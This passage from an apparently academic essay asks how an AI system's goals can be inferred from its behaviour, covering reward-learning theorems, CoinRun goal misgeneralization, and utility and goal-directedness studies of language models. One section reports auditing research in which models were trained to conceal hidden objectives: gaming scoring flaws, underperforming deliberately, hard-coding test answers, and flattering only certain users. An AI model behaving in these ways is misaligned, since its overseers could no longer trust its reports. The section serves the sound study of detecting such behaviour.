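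Another suggestion was to use people's own statements as evidence. People say they would exercise more if they were more rational, which seems to contradict the degenerate pairs. Armstrong answers that speaking is also behaviour. Using "I like tea" as evidence of liking tea requires assuming that the speaker is honest and knows her own mind, which is another normative assumption. This seems right, although most people would happily make that assumption.

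Steven Byrnes instead questioned the form of the explanation, arguing that people aren't agents pursuing a utility function, so it's no surprise that there is no best way to describe them as such. Taken literally, this can't be an objection to the theorems, since for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Byrnes recognised this, adding that the model applies to people only in the sense in which it applies to everything. His point is that it may therefore not describe anything in the person.

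A result about many people at once shows what a real failure to fit looks like. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers reward models, which give a numerical score to each possible response, trained on the pooled preferences of several people. Suppose most people prefer tea to coffee, most prefer coffee to cocoa and most prefer cocoa to tea. Whatever scores $r$ the three drinks get, the differences around the circle cancel:

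$$\bigl(r_{\text{tea}}-r_{\text{coffee}}\bigr)+\bigl(r_{\text{coffee}}-r_{\text{cocoa}}\bigr)+\bigl(r_{\text{cocoa}}-r_{\text{tea}}\bigr)=0$$

No scores can match the majorities, because all three differences would have to be positive. A planner with enough exceptions could still reproduce the choices, but the reward would no longer explain them.

Byrnes proposed learning the concept of wanting from examples. A new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by watching a colleague point out cases, even if nobody can define the word and some cases remain unclear. Similarly, one could train a model to predict people and then label many instances of human motivation in it. This is a sensible way around the theorems, but it doesn't refute them, because the labels are human judgements about what counts as wanting and are therefore still normative assumptions.

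### A known goal and an unknown choice

Armstrong and Mindermann do not address prediction because they assume that the observer knows the whole policy, while real observers see only part of it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer who knows an AI system's goal can predict about the system in a new environment. They assume that the system chooses optimally given its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the old environment.

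In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, and two in five patients have good blood pressure. The records contain the following shares of all patients:

| | Good blood pressure, treatment works | Good blood pressure, treatment fails | Poor blood pressure, treatment works | Poor blood pressure, treatment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
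| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose it must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The records don't show how the three in five patients without good blood pressure would respond to either treatment if they had it. So treatment 0 could work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment 1 for anywhere from 40% to 100%.

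Because these ranges overlap, the system could prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct one world model in which treatment 1 does better (80% to 20%) and another in which treatment 0 does better (80% to 40%). Both models fit all the old records, so an observer can't tell which one the system has learned.

They prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best possible result in the new environment is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. Ruling out decisions is easier when the new conditions were already common. If nine in ten patients had had good blood pressure from the start, each range would have been only 10 percentage points wide. The result holds whatever the system's internal design, as long as some world model describes its choices.

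A compression test could break the tie by choosing the world model with the shorter description. That would be a reasonable way to guess the system's next decision, but the system might have learned the longer model.

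## Controlled experiments on behaviour outside the training distribution

The medical system with two possible world models shows a general weakness of the compression test. The test scores a goal on recorded situations, but people usually want to know a system's goal to predict what it will do in other situations. This is the off-distribution objection. Unlike the mechanism objection, it concerns observable behaviour, so researchers can study it by training a system in one kind of situation and moving it to another.

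### What a short description guarantees

One reply is that simplicity is itself a reason to trust a hypothesis on new cases. This is partly right, and a theorem known as the Occam bound shows how far it goes. Suppose that a hypothesis takes $K$ bits to state in a code fixed in advance, and that someone checks it on $n$ independent cases. In the form that *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

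$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. For any single hypothesis, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its observed error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
2. Allow each hypothesis of $K$ bits a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-K}$. If no description in the code is the beginning of another, these allowances add up to at most $\delta$.
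3. Set $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to the allowance and solve for $\varepsilon$.

For a 10-bit hypothesis, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{(6.93+3.00)/2000}$, or about 7 percentage points. A goal that mispredicts 5% of the 1,000 cases therefore has a true error rate of at most about 12%. With only 100 cases, the margin would be 22 points.

The guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that any prior over hypotheses will do, even one unrelated to how the data arose. The bound works because there are few short hypotheses, so it is unlikely that one of them fits many cases by luck. There are many more long hypotheses, so a lucky fit among them is more likely. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the bound to decision trees, which classify cases through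 a series of yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{2^d}$ possible trees of depth $d$, so specifying one of depth 10 takes about 1,024 bits. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be about 60 percentage points, which is nearly useless.

The bound requires independent cases, so 1,000 mazes count as 1,000 cases but 1,000 moves in one maze don't. More importantly, the new cases must come from the same distribution as the old ones. If no situation is more than twice as common in the new setting as in the old, the error rate can at most double. But the bound guarantees nothing about kinds of situations that never occurred in the old setting.

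Rare situations are nearly as unhelpful for telling two goals apart. If the goals disagree in 1% of cases, one that is wrong in all of those cases has only one extra percentage point of error, well inside the 7-point margin.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

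Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with the coin moved. A policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. An agent can pick up a coin just by passing it, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence that it was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think their agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

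Moving the coin does not rule out that the agent wants to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made that wall passable. The agent reached it in 114 runs and continued through it every time, which strongly favours "go right" over "go to the wall".

The same experiment shows how looking inside a network can mislead. Besides the part that chooses moves, the network has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps guide training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. Someone who took these estimates for the agent's goal, an easy mistake, would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But the critic doesn't choose the moves, so its estimates were a poor candidate for the operative goal.

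In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to miss it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

Training in mazes required more variety. Langosco and colleagues' mouse kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used a similar maze and found that ordinary training produced a policy that sought the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When a dish, rather than a corner, marked the cheese's usual place, 1% was enough. The paper also proves that a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level that separates the two goals can still count as nearly optimal in training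 if those levels are rare enough. The Occam bound misses rare errors for much the same reason.

### How much evidence one test provides

In training, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same moves, so a record of any length provides $\log_2 1=0$ bits of evidence for one over the other.

Now suppose that the coin lies off the route to the right-hand end, and that each goal gives 95% probability to its own prediction and 5% to the other's. If the agent runs past the coin, the evidence for "go right" is

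$$\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 4.2\text{ bits}$$

or odds of 19 to 1. Five independent tests with the same result would raise the odds to about 2.5 million to 1. This is encouraging for anyone who can arrange such tests, because a handful of them can settle what the whole training record could not.

Moving the coin at random is much less informative. Armstrong and colleagues also produced an agent that goes back for the coin. It got the coin in 71.70% of the levels, compared with 59.13% for the first agent. If an observer watches the first agent and records only whether it gets the coin, each level gives on average about 0.05 bits of evidence about which of the two agents is playing. It would take about 80 levels to match one clean test.

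To produce the second agent, their algorithm compared images from 50 levels of the new kind with the rewards from training. It generated two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at a picture of each. That choice supplies one bit of feedback, which is enough to decide between two equally plausible goals that fit the record equally well. But many other goals also fit the record, and because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at those two.

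Without a test where the candidate goals predict different behaviour, the compression test can only favour the goal that takes fewer bits to state. Training may not favour the same goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. A code that took fewer bits to state colours than shapes would have given the right prediction in the first experiment and often the wrong one in the second.

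The test does much better when the record includes the new situations. Langosco and colleagues applied the method of "Agents and Devices" to paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When they moved the goal but the path still led to its old position, the agent mixture needed 14.1 nats to encode the path and the device mixture needed 30, which gives odds of about 8 million to 1 for an agent. When they changed the starting point and the path was mostly random, the device mixture did slightly better (69 nats to 72). They use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new environment but the agent mixture predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does. The goal in this definition is therefore a goal fitted to the policy's behaviour, and the researchers say their experiments don't show that the agent runs an internal search.

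### Fitting the mouse that sometimes wants cheese

One short goal predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour well even after the coin is moved. The behaviour of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is harder to describe, because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Peli Grietzer, a coauthor of the paper, explains the statistics behind the rule with three distances more fully.

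Grietzer started with 10,000 runs, kept the 5,239 in which the mouse had to choose between the two routes, and tried eleven features of the maze. Six of the features predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". A rule using all six was right in 84.1% of the mazes, compared with 82.4% for a rule using the three distances that Mini and colleagues kept.

The six-feature rule is better by bit count. Its extra 1.7 points save about 200 bits over the whole set, while its three additional coefficients take perhaps 20 bits to state. But it makes little sense as an account of what attracts the mouse. Under this rule, more steps between the cheese and the corner make the mouse *more* likely to go for the cheese, although that feature has the opposite effect when used alone. Several of the distances are highly correlated, so the regression can use one to correct for another. Grietzer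 therefore declined to treat the additional features as real influences.

So the best compression differed from the best guess about causes, and Grietzer relied partly on interventions to decide between them. Lengthening the route to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same reliably made the mouse less likely to head for it. The evidence about the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is weaker, because predictions for a second batch of 10,000 runs were no less accurate without it. Mini and colleagues' conclusion that visual closeness attracts the mouse depends on this distance, so it deserves less confidence than their other findings, although they report mostly consistent results for more than a dozen other networks.

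Grietzer also asks whether the mouse is better described by one utility function or by a set of habits. If the mouse placed one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and preferred to get things sooner, only the number of steps to each should affect its choice. Straight-line distances also affect it, which counts against this description. A description based on competing habits, each stronger in mazes that resemble the ones where training rewarded it, might be shorter than a utility function that mixes distances oddly. But a different utility function might also work, such as one where the mouse gains a little on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. Grietzer doubts that this would fit the data but doesn't test it.

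Mini and colleagues edited the network, and their results give some support to the idea of separate habits. They recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracting that change made the mouse less likely to seek cheese. Adding a similar change for the corner made it more likely to go there. Making both edits at once produced both effects. However, adding more of the cheese change didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner change didn't reduce corner-seeking, so neither change can be used to both raise and lower the strength of a goal.

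One reader of Grietzer's analysis thought the network was too weak to support general conclusions, and predicted that a plain cheese-seeking model would become simpler and more accurate as maze-solving networks improved. The prediction is reasonable, and results from one small network can't refute it.

### Agents with a known training history

Brown and Young's experiment is larger and more systematic. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, and then trained some of the agents again on a different object. They tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a training goal. The training had never rewarded an agent for preferring one of these objects to another.

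The preferences were nevertheless fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, where a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and for 89.7% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

This passes the compression test, though not by a huge margin. Recording the preferred object in every pair takes 276 bits. Ranking the 24 objects takes about 79 bits, and at 89.7% accuracy the exceptions take about 132 more, for a total of about 211. One ranking can therefore summarise an agent's behaviour in situations it never met in training. But whoever fitted the ranking had already seen three quarters of those situations. An observer who had seen only the training mazes, which each contained a single object, would have had no evidence about most of the ranking.

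Brown and Young therefore tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. In their model, colours and shapes each have a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a set level. Suppose that this level is 1, that all values start at 0 and that the agent learns every feature equally fast:

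| After training on | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The red diamond starts the second stage with 0.5 from its colour, so training adds only 0.5 more, split between "red" and "diamond". In this simplified case, an agent whose latest training rewarded only red diamonds would still prefer red crosses.

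The full model allows for real networks learning some features faster than others and partly confusing features with one another. It uses 57 numbers to cover 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. This version did better than one that considered only the latest training goal, which is evidence that old goals persist. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order explains little of the overall variation.

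This is a promising answer to the off-distribution objection because it draws on evidence that the behavioural record lacks. So far, though, Brown and Young have used only one type of network, one kind of maze and one training run per agent, and their model assumes that the values of colour and shape are additive.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Language models allow a different kind of test, the auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a model to behave in some hidden way and another group tries to discover the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model detected its objective. It contrasts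 this with another game from 2025, in which investigators who could see only the models' replies failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The agent investigated 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Each of the four combined one of two methods of instilling the behaviour with one of two methods of training the model not to confess. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

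The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which has a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the models' internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but on the hardest ones the agent did about 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

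Ordinary conversations reveal a hidden behaviour only if they trigger it. Models that always flatter the user, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond do so in everyday replies, and the investigating agent reliably caught them by chatting. But another hidden behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Conversations with other people contain no evidence of it, just as CoinRun's training levels contain no evidence of what the trained agent does when the coin moves.

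The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model. When it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

The compression test can only compare hypotheses that someone has thought of, and another result shows that this limits it in practice. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity picked up signs of competitive programming, but the agent investigating the model usually went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one.

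These models are imperfect stand-ins for systems that acquire goals by accident. Some of the behaviours, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, are hardly goals. Goals instilled by such narrow training may also leave clearer traces than goals that emerge gradually.

### Counting behaviour under all possible inputs

A defender of the constitutive claim can reply, as with the two maze programs, that the data should include what the system would do under every possible input. On that view, the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right all along.

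But description length depends on both which inputs occur and how often. The maze network's inputs are images of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours. At 8 bits per colour, nearly all of the $2^{98{,}304}$ possible images look like static. If every image counted equally, the network's goal would depend almost entirely on how it responds to static. To avoid this, someone has to decide which inputs are sensible.

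Restricting the inputs to mazes doesn't remove the choice. Suppose that a mouse goes to the cheese when it is near the fork and to the corner otherwise. Let each simple goal take 10 bits to state and the conditional rule 30. Using the same two-part code as before, 100 mazes would take the following numbers of bits:

| Mazes with the cheese near / far | "Reach the cheese" | "Reach the corner" | "Cheese if near, otherwise corner" |
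|---|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 23 | 113 or less | 37 |
| 50 / 50 | 113 | 113 | 37 |
| 1 / 99 | 113 or less | 23 | 37 |

The best description of the same mouse depends on how many of the mazes have the cheese near. If the cheese is near in 99 of them, "reach the cheese" takes about 23 bits and the conditional rule takes about 37, so the simple goal is better. If the cheese is far in 99 of them, "reach the corner" is better than the conditional rule by the same margin. With 50 of each, either simple goal takes about 113 bits, more than the plain record, and the conditional rule is by far the best description.

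The defender can correctly answer that the mix stops mattering once there is enough data, because the conditional rule eventually wins with any mix that includes both kinds of maze. But with unlimited data, an approximate goal eventually loses to a description of the network itself. The real maze network has 3.5 million parameters, which take about 56 million bits to state at 16 bits each. The rule with three distances needs about 0.67 bits per maze for its errors. After roughly 84 million mazes, the network's parameters would be the shorter description, ignoring the randomness in its choices. An approximate goal can remain the best description only if the record is limited or the observer tolerates errors up to some chosen limit.

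The observer could weight situations by how often the system will meet them in use. The Occam bound then applies again if the observer can sample from those situations. But the same network could then have different goals in different jobs.

Another option is to look for the most revealing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this during training, with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the available levels, ordinary training produced an agent that sought the corner, while every version with an adversary produced one that sought the cheese. An adversary that could move the cheese produced a cheese-seeker even when the cheese was in the corner in all the original levels. However, measuring the shortfall requires knowing the intended goal.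 Someone trying to discover an unknown goal can only look for situations where the candidate goals they have thought of predict different behaviour.

A mixture of habits can still amount to one goal if the trade-offs between them are stable. Brown and Young's agents have values from different stages of training, yet a single ranking predicts most of their choices. Grietzer suspects that the maze mouse's priorities, by contrast, change as it moves through a maze, so that it might favour the corner from one square and the cheese from the next. Choices at the fork can't show this, because there is only one per maze. Testing it would require comparing the mouse's choices at many positions in the same maze.

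## Studies of goals in language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies further train many of these models to be helpful assistants, and some to act as agents that run programs or use other tools. Unlike the maze mouse's record, which contained only moves, a language model's record consists mostly of words, including statements about its goals. An observer therefore has to decide how far to believe those statements.

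### Is agent-like behaviour enough?

Philosophers who apply interpretationism to language models disagree about how much they can infer from behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that these models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. They argue that this view is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model coins a name for something new and then uses it to refer to that thing. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain such cases, and interpretationists hold that a system has these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

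In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, but they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

The philosopher Keith Frankish is more doubtful. He has suggested that a chatbot is playing a "chat game", in which its only aim is to make suitable contributions to a conversation. This rival fitted goal predicts much the same replies from an assistant as "it wants to help me fix my code". It covers far more conversations, but like "it wants to win at Go", it is short to state and hard to use, because the observer has to work out what a suitable reply would be.

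In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) agree with Dennett that a belief doesn't require an explicit internal representation, though they think one might be sufficient. They still conclude that it is often very hard to say what a current language model believes or wants.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

One way to look for a model's goals is to make it choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Their method has four steps:

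1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".
2. Ask the same question several times, usually ten, and also with the outcomes in the opposite order. The share of answers favouring $x$ is the model's probability of preferring $x$ to $y$.
3. Give each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and fit these numbers to the answers using

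$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

4. Check whether the fitted utilities predict the model's choices between pairs left out of the fitting.

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the utility scale into a probability. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios of outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%.

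This easily passes the compression test. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so recording the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of all 500 takes only about 3,770 bits. Including the bits needed to correct its errors, the ranking gives a shorter description if it correctly predicts just over 60% of the pairs, and at 90% accuracy it would halve the total.

But a consistent ranking doesn't by itself show that a model has a goal. A program that always chose the longer sentence would never produce a cycle, and neither would any other rule that gives each outcome one number and picks the higher. Mazeika and colleagues tested for superficial rules of this kind. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and relabelled the options, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. These results are strong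 evidence against a sentence-length rule, but not against a rule that picks whichever outcome people generally describe as better. Such a rule would not refer to any goal of the model's own, and it would be a much stronger rival than the bit map.

When a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forces a choice. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit much better when answers are averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

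That is weak support, because averaging would cancel a mere habit of saying "A" just as well. Averaging also changes the data that the utilities have to explain. In the raw answers, the rule "say A when unsure" predicts the letter nearly every time, while with equal utilities alone, each answer takes one bit to record. The shortest description of the raw answers would therefore combine a ranking with a rule about letters, which belongs to a device model.

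Mazeika and colleagues obtained their most alarming results by fitting a curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ to a model's utilities for saving different numbers of people, then calculating how many lives in one country the model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. When the slope is shallow, a small difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate. The ratio summarises a pattern in the answers and does not show that GPT-4o follows such a policy when lives are at stake.

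Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, to test whether the fitted utilities predict less constrained behaviour. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond choices between "A" and "B", though the models were still only answering questions.

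They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal values. In larger models, probes could recover the utilities almost as accurately as the fitting procedure. The information is therefore present in those models, but probing can't show whether they use it to choose.

Retraining comes closer to an intervention. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training and test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore required the model to apply its new preferences to new pairs of outcomes, but hardly ever to new outcomes. The training also adjusted the model's answers directly, so the result doesn't show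 that the model had a stored utility for the training to replace.

### Separating effort from ability

A model can fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. MEG, the causal measure of how well a goal predicts a policy, doesn't distinguish the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does so by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

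$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{result of random choices}}$$

All three results are averages over many attempts. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, random choices give an average height of 15 cm and perfect choices give 17.5 cm. If a model could measure perfectly and its towers averaged 17 cm, it would gain 2 cm of the possible 2.5 cm over random choices and score $2/2.5=0.8$.

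To estimate a model's ability, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. They asked it to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it made similar errors on every block. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of the models. All eight date from early 2025 or before,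 so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The separate tests provide information about the planner that the towers alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine how to divide a policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Measuring the abilities separately narrows the possible divisions, but only if we assume that a model uses more of its ability on small tasks than on large ones.

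Even then, a model that falls short because it stops measuring early may be pursuing "build the tallest tower" half-heartedly, or it may be fully pursuing "build a tall tower quickly". The researchers acknowledge that companies may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. One could test whether a model is saving time by letting a single action return twenty measurements. If it is, it should then build better towers, while a model that wasn't aiming for accuracy might ignore most of the numbers.

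### Comparing moves with a decoded map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of a language model's behaviour with an examination of its network. The model is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It receives a complete text map of a grid, showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chooses one move at a time. The researchers ran it ten times in each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from completely open to full mazes.

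The goal "reach the goal square" predicted the model's moves well, but less well in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model succeeded in every run where it first needed a key to open a door.

One weakness was that the model sometimes went for keys it didn't need. In a grid with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys usually help players progress in games.

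Adding a second goal, "collect keys", may not shorten the description overall. If the model would otherwise have taken each route half the time, knowing that it prefers keys saves about 0.09 bits per run, or 9 bits over a hundred runs. Naming one more goal from a list of a thousand takes about the same number of bits. The preference may well be real, but this record is too short for the compression test to support it clearly.

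The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values just before it began to reason. A probe that was a small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it identified 75.7%, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. The reconstructed maps were blurred, usually placing the model and the goal within about two squares of their true locations but showing the walls poorly.

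If the decoded map is what the model believes, some of its mistakes might be sensible given errors in that map. The table compares the model's moves with the best moves on the true map and on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves that are best on the true map | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Share of mistakes that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
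| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistaken moves would be best moves if the decoded map were correct. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some agreement would arise by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually best, so many mistakes would count as best moves even on a map with the goal in a random place.

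The decoded map also predicts the moves less accurately overall than the true map, at 82.5% against 86.9%. Assuming that the model represents the grid correctly would therefore give a shorter description of its behaviour. The researchers attribute the difference to their choice of a single most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they accepted any move that was best for one of several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map did.

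That improvement is less impressive when measured in bits. A correct prediction saves 2 bits if it narrows four moves to one, 1 bit if it narrows them to two, and only 0.4 bits if it leaves three. Accepting more positions makes a prediction more likely to be right partly because it rules out fewer moves. A fair comparison would give each move a probability and count the bits, as "Agents and Devices" does.

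After the model reasoned, the probes identified about 60% of squares, down from 75%, and located the goal less accurately. But another probe, trained to predict the model's next ten moves, got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Its predictions of all first five moves were better before reasoning, but even then were right only 7.3% of the time (chance would give 0.1%). The model seems to start with a rough map and a vague plan, and to finish reasoning with a fairly definite next move.

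None of this establishes that the decoded map causes the moves. The researchers replaced internal values with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced values in every layer at once, either where the network reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the network computes about the grid is much like showing it a different grid, so this is weaker evidence than Mini and colleagues obtained for the maze mouse's cheese channels. The researchers also probed for a representation of the goal's location, which is closer to a belief than to the aim of getting there.

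### Doubts about both methods

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a network has the same problems as studying its behaviour. A probe for goals learns from examples that someone has labelled as having a goal, so any uncertainty about the labels carries over to its results. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may also pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe trained on one might miss the others. This is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector, but researchers could still find out how a particular network works.

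Their other objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Examining its brain would reveal that it is looking for something yellow, but not that it is searching for cheese. But this case seems to favour looking inside. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, an observer can't distinguish the two goals from the mouse's behaviour. An observer who knew that the mouse looks for yellow could predict what it will do when someone adds a yellow toy.

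Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice performing a task represent how far they have progressed through it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice don't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A search for a stored goal could therefore fail even in an animal that reliably reaches its goal. GPT-OSS-20B may be similar, since the goal's location becomes harder to decode just when the next move becomes easier to decode.

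Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals they have. This would help with the off-distribution objection if the simulations covered the right situations. They concede that the ways people use language models keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not be later.

### When both goals and beliefs are unknown

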